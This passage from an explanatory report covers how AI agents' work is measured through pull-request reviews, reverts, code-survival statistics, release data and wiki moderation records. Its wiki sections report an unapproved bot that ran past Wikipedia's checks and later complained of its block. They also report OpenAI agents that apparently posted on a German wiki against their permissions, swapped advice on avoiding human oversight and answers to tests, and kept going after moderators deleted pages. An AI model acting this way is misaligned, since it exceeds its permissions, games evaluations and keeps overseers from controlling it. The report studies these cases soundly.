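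*Who Pays the Review Cost?* has the same authors and reports the same number of respondents and countries, so it appears to draw on the same survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It examines when an AI PR is worth reviewing at all. Respondents didn't consider AI authorship enough reason to reject a PR. They wanted a limited change, an explanation grounded in the project, and evidence beyond the automated tests. They also wanted a contributor who answers questions and someone who will maintain the code after it is merged.

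### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers sometimes record that they refused a pull request (PR) because they believed it was AI-generated. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for PRs whose title or label contained terms such as "slop", a common word for low-quality AI-generated content. Removing false matches left 1,786 PRs from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 5 or fewer for most of the first year to 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged 11 of the PRs and closed half of the unmerged ones within about six and a half hours.

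The researchers read the discussions and coded the reasons that maintainers gave. A PR could have more than one. The table shows some of them, with a second count that leaves out the two projects with the most cases, Hugging Face's transformers and the Python library click:

| Reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
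| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Build failed | 42 | 40 |
| Opposition to AI contributions in principle | 9 | 6 |

The two projects supplied about 42% of the PRs but more than three quarters of those without a stated reason, so the missing reasons largely reflect how these two projects handle PRs. Their maintainers may be tired, or they may have a policy of not replying to such submissions.

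Only some of these reasons are evidence about the work. A failed build or an incorrect fix counts against whoever produced the code. A breach of the AI policy may be only a missing disclosure. The click project doesn't allow generative AI at all, so a refusal there can follow the rules even if the code is perfect. Some platforms have similar rules against AI-written text. The reason "looks AI" gives the analyst almost no information.

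Maintainers may also be wrong about whether code was AI-generated. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% disclosed it after a maintainer asked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code without help. Raskin and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that only 4.1% of contributors protested. But a newcomer who is wrongly accused may leave without protesting, so the true number of mistakes could be higher.

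The dataset also can't show how maintainers treat AI contributions in general, because it contains only PRs that somebody disliked enough to flag. The tiny share merged results from how the researchers found the cases. To estimate bias, they would need comparable PRs that maintainers didn't flag, including some written by people.

### Prejudice and reasonable caution

A reviewer who treats identical code differently because of its author isn't necessarily prejudiced. Suppose a maintainer knows from experience that 70% of people's PRs to a project are good, compared with 50% of agents' PRs. On a first reading, 90% of good PRs and 30% of bad ones look correct. If a PR looks correct, the chance that it really is good is

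$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 87.5\%$$

for a person and

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%$$

for an agent. A maintainer who wants to be at least 80% sure will merge the first and ask for more tests on the second. They apply the same standard to both and use authorship as evidence about what they can't see in the code. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Prejudice would mean refusing the agent's PR even when it seemed just as likely to be good.

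Maintainers can also reasonably refuse a PR over concerns about ownership. If nobody will answer questions about the code next year, merging it gives them more work, however well the agent wrote it. A refusal for this reason is very weak evidence about the agent's ability to program.

Even reasonable caution therefore makes merge rate a less accurate measure of an agent. In the example, the agent's PR fares worse than an identical human one because of what earlier agents submitted. Reviewers' beliefs can also be out of date. If agents improve quickly and maintainers still expect the quality they saw a year ago, merge rates will rise more slowly than quality. *Merged, Not Measured* found a link between how a project treated agents' PRs in the past and how it treats them now. Outdated beliefs could explain this link, but so could lasting prejudice or a fixed policy.

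An experiment can indicate how much of a gap in real records comes from reviewers' bias. At Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds than junior ones of meeting strong resistance in code review, even after adjustment for the kind of change. Butler and colleagues compared this with the effect of job title alone in their own experiment and estimated that bias could account for roughly a third of the gap. They offer this only as an order of magnitude because the two studies measured different things at different companies. A similar estimate for agents would need an experiment in which reviewers decide whether to merge identical PRs, some of which appear to come from an agent.

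The leniency design can test whether reviewers hold agents to a stricter standard, without an experiment. In the example of the two reviewers, suppose that 30% of the extra *human* PRs merged by the lenient one later need fixing. If about 30% of the extra *agent* PRs also need fixing, the reviewers are applying similar standards to both, even if they merge far fewer of the agent's PRs overall. If only 15% do, the strict reviewer is rejecting agent PRs that are less likely to need fixing than the human PRs they reject. Economists call this an outcome test. It can't separate prejudice from an outdated belief, since either would make reviewers too strict with agents. It also assumes that maintainers find and fix faults in agents' code as readily as in people's.

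## Reverts, fixes and other outcomes after acceptance

The outcome test requires knowing which merged pull requests later needed fixing. GitHub has no field for that, so researchers reconstruct it from each project's later history. They look for changes that undo or repair the merged work, or that edit its individual lines. These outcomes exist only for work that maintainers accepted.

### Reverts

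Standard tools leave a trace when someone undoes a change. GitHub's revert button gives the new PR a title that starts with "Revert", and the command `git revert` writes the identifier of the undone commit into the new commit's message. An analyst can search for these traces and link each revert to the work it undid. The search misses work that people undo by hand, for example by deleting the faulty lines in an ordinary commit.

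Many faults never lead to a revert because repairing the code is often easier than removing it, so estimates based on reverts tend to be imprecise. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects and estimated that agents' lines were reverted at 1.42 times the rate of people's lines. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate for agents could be much lower or much higher than for people.

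### Follow-up fixes

Repairs are harder to find than reverts, because a later PR often doesn't name the one that caused the problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started from 6,774 merged agent PRs and 5,044 merged human ones. For each, they looked for later PRs that met four conditions:

1. The same project merged the later PR within 30 days of the first.
2. AIDev classifies the later PR as a fix.
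3. Both PRs changed at least one of the same files.
4. The shared files included at least one that doesn't change in nearly every PR, as changelogs and generated files do.

Two PRs can touch the same file for unrelated reasons, so the researchers and a language model then judged the 4,766 matching pairs. In a later check, 54 of 60 pairs that the model had classified as fixes really were fixes.

To compare agents with people, the researchers kept only PRs whose full 30 days fell before the human data ended in late June 2025. Of the remaining PRs, 3.68% of the 2,012 by agents had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 by humans. Within the same projects, agent PRs had 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

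The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, the odds would be $0.1/0.9 = 0.11$. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.62 gives odds of 0.18 for agents, or a probability of $0.18/1.18$, about 15%. At the actual human rate of 2.34%, the same odds ratio gives 3.7% for agents, or about 14 more fixes per 1,000 merges.

The method misses fixes that came after 30 days, changed only other files, or were part of a PR with another main purpose. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because they applied the same rules to both groups. But they looked for fixes only among the PRs in AIDev. AIDev includes all the agent PRs that its searches found but only 6,618 human ones, about eight per project over six months, so they probably missed many fixes that people made.

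This matters because people made 89% of the fixes the study found to human PRs, but only 27% of those to agent PRs. Missing fixes made by people would therefore undercount fixes to human PRs more. If the search found every fix made by an agent but only half of those made by people, the true fix rates would be very roughly 4.7% for agent PRs and 4.4% for human PRs, and most of the gap would disappear. The 1.62 could be a considerable overestimate.

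Comparing agent PRs with each other avoids some of this problem. Within a project, an agent PR that took ten times as many commits before merging as another had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix afterwards. Heavy revision before a merge may therefore signal a higher chance of a later fix.

### Survival of individual lines

Researchers can also follow each line of code until someone changes it, rather than look for particular events. GitClear, a company that analyses code, had reported that as AI assistants spread, code was more often rewritten soon after it was written. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether agents' code is quickly rewritten in this way.

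In their study, a line is "born" when a project merges the PR that contains it, and "modified" when a later commit changes or deletes it. They traced lines with `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line and can also run forwards to find the last commit in which a line still existed. Lines that nobody had modified by the end of 2025 are *censored*, meaning that they lasted at least that long but their full lifespan is unknown.

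A survival curve shows the share of lines still unmodified at each time after merging. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, uses censored lines for as long as they were under observation. Suppose a study follows five lines from different PRs. Someone modifies one on day 10 and another on day 30. Two remain unmodified on day 100, when the study ends. The last line's PR was merged late, so the study could follow it for only 20 days.

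On day 10, four of the five lines survive, or 80%. By day 30, only three lines are still under observation, and one of them changes. The estimated survival is then $0.8 \times \frac{2}{3} = 53\%$. Counting the censored line as permanently unmodified would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 50%. In general,

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of lines modified at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still unmodified and under observation just before.

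The Cox model compares two such curves. It uses the hazard, which is the rate at which lines that have survived so far are modified, and assumes that one group's hazard is a fixed multiple of the other's:

$$h_{\text{agent}}(t) = HR \times h_{\text{human}}(t).$$

The multiple $HR$ is the hazard ratio. The model estimates it by comparing the groups each time a line changes, among the lines that were unmodified until then. Suppose half of those lines always come from agents. If agents' lines account for half of the changes, the hazard ratio is 1. If they account for 60%, it is $60/40 = 1.5$.

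A hazard ratio can also be turned into a survival rate, because under this assumption $S_{\text{agent}}(t) = S_{\text{human}}(t)^{HR}$. If 75% of people's lines are unmodified after six months, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 65% of agents' lines are unmodified ($0.75^{1.5} \approx 0.65$), and a ratio of 0.8 means that 79% are.

Rahman and colleagues compared agents' code with human code in the same projects, giving every PR equal weight. The hazard ratio for modification was 0.83, meaning that people modified agents' code later or less often than human code. The ratio was 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined and 0.95 for Devin, whose code didn't differ detectably from human code.

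### What these outcomes miss

| Outcome | Faults it misses | Sound work it counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Those that someone repaired or never noticed | Changes undone because plans changed |
| Linked fix | Those fixed late, in other files or not at all | Changes wrongly matched to a fix for older code |
| Modified line | Those in code that nobody has touched since | Code that someone extended, moved or restyled |

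A fault has to be noticed before anyone can fix it. The Codex change to wavesurfer.js that was meant to store frequency data did nothing useful, but it would count as a success in all three rows as long as nobody noticed. Survival records also favor unused code, because a popular feature attracts bug reports and requests for more, while a script that no one runs can have a perfect record.

Good code also changes because the project around it grows, so *Will It Survive?* treats a modification as neutral rather than as a defect. Some modifications don't affect what the code does. The same researchers' later study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describes a commit in the project lingo.dev that was the first to modify 128 of Devin's lines. The commit only restyled them to satisfy an automated check, but its title began with "fix:", so a keyword search would have counted it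 as a repair. Across the study, 18.8% of the changes to lines' content affected only whitespace.

### Changes that fix bugs

From May 2025 to May 2026, Xia and Miller tracked the lines that people and agents added and classified the commits that later changed them. For changes of all kinds, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45) compared with people's lines in the same project, which is no clear difference. For corrective changes, which fix bugs or security problems or revert earlier work, the ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

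Agents' lines changed much more often than people's in some projects and much less often in others, which the overall figure doesn't show. The hazard ratio for agents' code was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of PRs a project merged without review. Together, the six project characteristics in the model explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

The corrective result depends on deciding what each commit was for. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and commit messages, and a language model for unclear cases. In a check of 100 commits, their labels agreed closely with a person's (a kappa of 0.94). But a small error in such rules can distort the results. In *Will It Survive?*, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that many agents add to their commits. This inflated the share of preventive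 changes to 29.7% for agents' code and 18.8% for people's code, when both were really about 4%.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data. The corrective hazard ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither differed significantly from 1. Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.49 needs confirmation with a second way of labelling commits, but these results don't refute it, because Xia and Miller used more recent data from different projects.

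Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. Such measures can rise without any increase in the number of fixes. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the share of commits that fixed bugs rose after projects adopted AI, mainly because the average number of commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month.

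### Who repairs agents' code

These studies seem to disagree about whether agents or people do the repairs:

| Study | What it counted | Share made by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | 73%, nearly all by the same agent |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by bug fixes over about a year | Just under half |
| *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | Commits that first modified a line, for any reason | 12% |

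Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies counted. It is natural to ask the agent that made a recent mistake to fix it, whereas later changes are often part of other work. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. In a sample of 20 of these changes, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar tasks.

The first and last figures are also biased in opposite directions. The first study overstates agents' share of repairs because AIDev is missing some human fixes. The last study understates it because it identifies agents mainly by the account that wrote each commit. Codex commits usually carry the developer's name, so most repairs by Codex are counted as human. The true share could therefore be far from both figures. Both studies found that when an agent worked on code written by agents, it was usually the same agent that had written the code.

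### Nine measurement choices

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tests how much such results depend on the method. It starts from the same code as the earlier study, 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged PRs added to 215 repositories, and varies nine choices researchers must make. The table shows how these choices affect the results for Devin. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are hazard ratios comparing Devin's lines with people's across all projects.

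| Choice | Effect on the result for Devin |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | 1.29 if the method recognises lines that move, 0.99 if it relies on line numbers (in a sample of the lines) |
| Which files to keep | 0.39 with third-party and generated files, 0.90 without |
| What to count | 0.90 for lines, 1.19 with equal weight for each PR, 1.56 for blocks of adjacent lines |
| What counts as a modification | 0.90 for any change, 0.85 for changes to the code's structure |
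| How to infer the purpose of a change | Keywords suggest that people change Devin's code for different reasons, language models find no difference |
| Which code to compare | 0.90 across projects, 1.06 within the same project |
| How to calculate uncertainty | An interval of 0.88 to 0.91, or of 0.43 to 1.89 |
| How long to follow the code | 0.90 with at least five months, 1.70 with at least eight |
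| How to identify who made a change | Agents made 14.3% of the modifying commits by author, 16.2% if co-author lines count |

Some of these alternatives are worse than others. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 36% of the modifications reported by the line-number method were real. The method can mistake a shift in line numbers for a change, and adding a line at the top of a file shifts every line below it. Counting third-party files makes human code look short-lived, because 96% of the lines in those files were in human PRs and projects replace such files as a whole.

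Counting lines and counting PRs measure different things. One Devin PR, to a project called pdfme, added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and only 4.8% of the PR's lines later changed. Counting lines gives this PR far more weight than a one-line fix, while counting PRs weights them equally. This PR also explains much of the effect of the longer follow-up, because requiring eight months of data excludes 142 of Devin's 412 PRs, including this one. When the researchers excluded those PRs but followed the rest for only five months, the hazard ratio was still 1.72.

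### Clustered errors

The choice of how to calculate uncertainty has the greatest effect on the conclusions about Devin. The simplest method treats every line as an independent observation, but a maintainer who reformats a 1,000-line file adds 1,000 modifications to the record with one decision. Lines from the same project also share maintainers and coding habits, so the thousandth line adds much less information than the first.

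*Clustered* standard errors allow for this by letting lines in the same group be related. A simple formula shows how much it can matter. If $N$ lines are divided into equal groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike lines in one group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then for estimating an average they carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent lines. With 200 projects of 3,000 lines each and $\rho = 0.1$, 600,000 lines are worth about 2,000. In the actual study, clustering by project made the standard error for Devin almost 50 times larger. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, the hundreds of thousands of lines carried about as much information as two or three hundred unrelated ones.

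### The specification curve

A specification curve plots the results of running an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices, ordered by size. Each combination is called a specification. The curve shows how the choices combine, which changing one at a time doesn't, and lets readers see whether a conclusion holds generally or only for a few combinations.

The researchers combined the choices about tracking, files, units, the definition of a modification and the projects compared. Leaving out combinations that their data didn't allow, they had 88 specifications. Half compare Devin with people, and half compare people with the "human-supervised" agents Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. In each half, 22 specifications compare code across projects and 22 within them. The researchers then calculated the uncertainty of each in several ways:

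| Comparison with people's code | Method for uncertainty | Modified later | No clear difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, across projects | Lines independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin, across projects | Clustered by PR | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Devin, across projects | Clustered by project | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within projects | Clustered by project | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Human-supervised, across projects | Clustered by project | 13 | 9 | 0 |
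| Human-supervised, within projects | Clustered by project | 11 | 10 | 1 |

In 15 of the 22 analyses, an analyst who treated lines of code as independent would conclude that people and agents modify Devin's code sooner than human code. With clustering by project, only 3 analyses support that conclusion. Clustering is the better method here because lines in the same project are related, so the 15 results mostly reflect false precision.

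Devin's 3 "sooner" results out of 22 could arise by chance, especially because the specifications share most of their data. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels for who wrote each PR and reran the whole specification curve, 500 times. At least 3 "sooner" results for Devin appeared in 35% of the shuffled versions, so chance could easily explain the real count. For the human-supervised agents, at least 13 "later" results appeared in only 0.8% of the shuffled versions.

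The finding for human-supervised agents is much more robust. Their hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 specifications, and the two exceptions both used the unreliable line-number method. But most of the evidence comes from Copilot, whose within-project hazard ratio was 0.65. For the other three agents, the data are too uncertain to show a difference from people.

The results also don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's. Only 31 projects contained code from both, so the within-project comparison could reliably detect only very large differences, with a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. Clustering prevents a false conclusion but doesn't make up for the small number of projects.

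### Output across a whole company

When individual faults are hard to trace, researchers can check whether a company has more problems overall after adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged PRs. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. Average PRs per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

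The share of PRs that were reverts didn't rise and may have fallen slightly, even though the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If less review had let many more serious faults through, reverts should have become more common. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable.

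The amount of repair work can grow even when its share of PRs is stable. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of reverts per developer to 1.4 times its earlier level and the number of all PRs to 1.8 times, so reverts became a smaller share of PRs even as their number grew. Bug-fix PRs grew faster than PRs in general, to 2.6 times their earlier level. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed faults in new AI-written code or older faults that developers finally had time for.

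He and colleagues also report that PRs labelled as AI-authored were less likely to be reverts, meaning that they less often undid earlier work. This is not a measure of their quality, because it doesn't show how often AI-authored PRs were themselves reverted. The study also had no data on outages or other incidents, which might reveal faults that reverts and fixes miss.

### Releases and users

Software can be merged and free of known faults and still be of no use to anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the extra code reaches. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased their output by very different amounts at different stages:

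| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An evaluation that counted lines of code would give a very different result from one that counted releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still have to do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

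They also examined four places where people get software: Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of these apps may not have been very good, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

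Downloads and ratings are closer than merges to what users value, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular agent. An app's audience also depends on its idea, price, marketing and competitors, and the marketplace data don't show which apps an agent helped to write.

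## Moderation actions and edit histories

Merges and downloads mostly reflect how good or useful an agent's work was. Moderation records are better for studying whether an agent followed the rules, because moderators enforce them. Wikis are especially useful because they publish both the moderators' actions and the edits themselves, including those nobody objected to.

### What a moderation record contains

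A code project keeps a change out until a maintainer accepts it. On Wikipedia, a change usually appears at once and stays until somebody objects, so an edit that nobody looks at counts as accepted.

| Entry | What triggers it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Someone saves a change | The exact change, its time and the account |
| Flag | A volunteer or an automatic filter finds something suspicious | A notice on the page or a message to the account |
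| Revert | An editor prefers the earlier version | A new version of the page, often with a reason |
| Deletion | An administrator removes a whole page | A log entry, while only administrators can still read the page |
| Block | An administrator expects the account to go on breaking rules | A log entry with a reason and a duration |
| Appeal | The blocked user asks for another look | A request and a reply, usually on the account's talk page, where editors leave it messages |

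Reverted text stays in the page's history, so an outsider can check whether it was accurate. Deleted pages are harder to check, because the log entry remains but most people can no longer read the text.

Every entry after the edit itself depends on three things: the quality of the contribution, whether it complied with the rules, and whether anyone was watching. Let $p$ be the share of an agent's edits that are poor, $r$ the share of its sound edits that nevertheless break a rule, and $w$ the chance that someone notices an objectionable edit and acts. If moderators never act without a reason, the share of edits that lead to a moderation action is

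$$A = w\,[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,].$$

Three invented agents show how misleading $A$ can be on its own:

| Agent | Poor edits ($p$) | Sound edits that break a rule ($r$) | Chance that someone acts ($w$) | Edits that lead to an action ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved bot on a busy wiki | 10% | 0% | 90% | 9% |
| Unapproved bot on a busy wiki | 10% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Unapproved bot on a deserted wiki | 60% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

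The two bots on the busy wiki write equally well, but one has ten times as many moderation actions against it. The bot on the deserted wiki is the worst of the three but has the fewest actions against it. Two cases from 2026 come close to these extremes.

### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and run through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, the account began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including ones on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight.

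IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that volunteers accepted some of the agent's changes at first. But volunteer patrollers review every new article, and on 6 March they flagged one of the agent's as AI-written. The agent then confirmed that it was an AI and added a note to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its work. It also admitted that it had not applied for the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot.

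A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page. Less than a week after the block, Chaotic Enby asked the agent there what it was for, and it answered at length and named its operator. Another editor then tried to stop it with a string of text meant to trigger Claude's safety features. The same method had stopped the agent just before the block, but this time it failed, and the agent posted a complaint about that editor's conduct. Wikipedia then withdrew the agent's access to the talk page too.

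Very little of the discussion about the agent's block concerned its articles. In *The Interrogation*, a post dated 12 March on its own blog, the agent called the block fair but complained that editors had barely mentioned its edits (TomWikiAssist, 2026). Elsewhere it insisted that they were "cited and accurate", but it isn't a neutral judge of its own work. It also claimed to have been editing for weeks, which doesn't fit an account that started in March. The Wikipedian's author considered the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors have since replaced that article with a redirect to another page, which doesn't imply that the text was wrong.

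The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial software firm. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that Jacobs told the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material the agent could probably supply, and that the ban was an overreaction. Jacobs had told the agent to edit but let it choose the articles and publish without approval. He also "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. One editor found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts to halt it, which could explain why the second failed. The account's behaviour therefore reflects Jacobs's decisions as well as the agent's.

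The block is good evidence that somebody ran a bot without approval, but weak evidence of how well the bot wrote. It isn't conclusive evidence of an autonomous agent either, since some editors wondered whether a person was playing a joke. One of them pointed out that moderators would do the same thing in either case, but an evaluator needs to know whether it was an autonomous agent or a person.

Accounts with the same number of blocks can also have behaved very differently. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits to many articles and ignoring warnings. It stopped without comment, and an administrator blocked it. HermeneuticMind and TomWikiAssist each have one block, although TomWikiAssist had disclosed what it was and answered questions.

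### When the rules forbid AI text

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline on large language models (LLMs) under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". Editors may still use LLMs to suggest refinements to their own writing or to help with translations. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the earlier guideline had only forbidden using AI to write new articles from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it.

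Chaotic Enby, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the guideline. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, that editors who had been cautiously optimistic about AI had become worried. The guideline's stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, which include a requirement that readers can verify what they read. This reasoning resembles that of the reviewer who uses authorship as evidence about faults that are hard to see. But under the guideline, an editor can remove a passage for being AI-written without finding anything wrong with it.

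Suppose an agent adds 100 passages a month, of which 20 contain errors. Editors find half of the errors and recognise 60 of the passages as AI-written, whether or not they contain errors. Editors remove 10 passages if the rules forbid only errors. If the rules also forbid AI text, they remove the 60 they recognise and another 4 in which they find errors. The removal rate rises from 10% to 64% although the agent's writing has not changed, and 48 of the 64 removed passages are accurate.

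In this example, removal depends mostly on how recognisable the agent's style is. Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup maintain a guide to the signs of AI writing, and an agent whose prose shows fewer of these signs would have fewer passages removed, even if it were no more accurate.

A Wikipedia rule changed on 20 March 2026, so a trend that spans that date reflects the rule change as well as any change in the agents. Comparisons between languages have a similar problem because each edition of Wikipedia sets its own rules. A comparable rule for whole articles has let editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for deletion without the usual discussion since August 2025. To assess accuracy, an analyst would do better to check a random sample of the agent's passages, including the reverted ones, against their sources.

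### What DseWiki's edit history revealed

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In early September 2026, independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had made thousands of edits there that spring and summer. The agents had used its pages as a message board to exchange advice on avoiding human oversight and answers to tests that OpenAI was giving them. They weren't supposed to write on the public internet, so any edit exceeded their permissions, regardless of its content.

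tbreak (2026) gives the dates from the researchers' report. The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, and their activity rose sharply in June. The wiki's moderators started deleting pages in June, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports, but the agents carried on, and one of them posted directions to a backup page. The moderators may therefore have missed the activity for anything from a week to a month. The public didn't learn of it for over three months. OpenAI had not disclosed it, although unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

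The full edit history of the little-used wiki contained the agents' messages, with times and account names, so the researchers could work out what the agents were doing and how the activity had grown. A count of deletions would have shown only that moderators had removed some unwanted pages.

News reports generally put the number of edits at more than 15,000. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives a consistent figure of roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki, and about 18,000 posts across all the sites examined. The number of agents is much less certain. The posts carried 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several.

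### Tracing the edits to OpenAI

Separating the agents' edits from ordinary ones was easy on this wiki. At about two edits a year, you would expect a quarter of an edit in six weeks, so almost nothing in those thousands could have come from the usual contributors. Showing whose agents they were took several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive by itself:

| Evidence | Why it points to OpenAI | Why it could mislead |
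|---|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents may have known who ran them | Anyone can choose such a name |
| 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | OpenAI often uses Azure, a cloud computing service | So do many other companies |
| A ChatGPT service that fetches web pages visited the wiki | OpenAI runs the service | Ordinary ChatGPT users can also cause such visits |
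| Activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI | Staff may have found the agents and shut them down | The timing could be a coincidence |

The Azure figure is better evidence that the edits came from one operator than that the operator was OpenAI. It shouldn't count as 17,000 separate clues, because one operator's choice of cloud service would explain nearly all of them. The other evidence makes an operator unrelated to OpenAI much less likely, though someone trying to implicate OpenAI could have imitated the names.

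OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. On 5 September, it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). This settled most of the question, but few analysts can count on such a confirmation. Without it, the case would have remained strong but circumstantial.

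The edit history can establish that these agents broke their rules, and roughly how, but not exactly what they did. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* notes that the researchers acknowledged gaps in their understanding of the agents' actions. An agent that describes breaking a restriction may not have broken it. The history also can't establish how likely another agent is to break its rules, because only OpenAI knows how many runs there were. Thousands of agents misbehaving would be a very high rate among ten thousand runs and a low one among ten million.

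### Searching for more cases

After the researchers published their data, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave it to an AI agent and had the agent look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A group of volunteers that includes Wiedermann-Möller says it has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers haven't linked the activity on most of the sites to any company.

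*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the sites was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. The researchers also found activity from before and after the period in the original report, whose dates covered only what they had found by then.

Could you estimate how many sites nobody has found? Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals, and one of their methods compares two independent searches. If the first search finds $n_1$ sites, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ sites appear in both, the estimated total is

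$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one group finds 10 sites and another finds 12, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. But the volunteers began with the first group's names and phrases, so their search was not independent. Searches that share clues tend to find the same sites, which increases the overlap $m$ and makes the estimate too low. Both searches could also miss agents that used different names and phrases.

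### Wikimedia searches its own records

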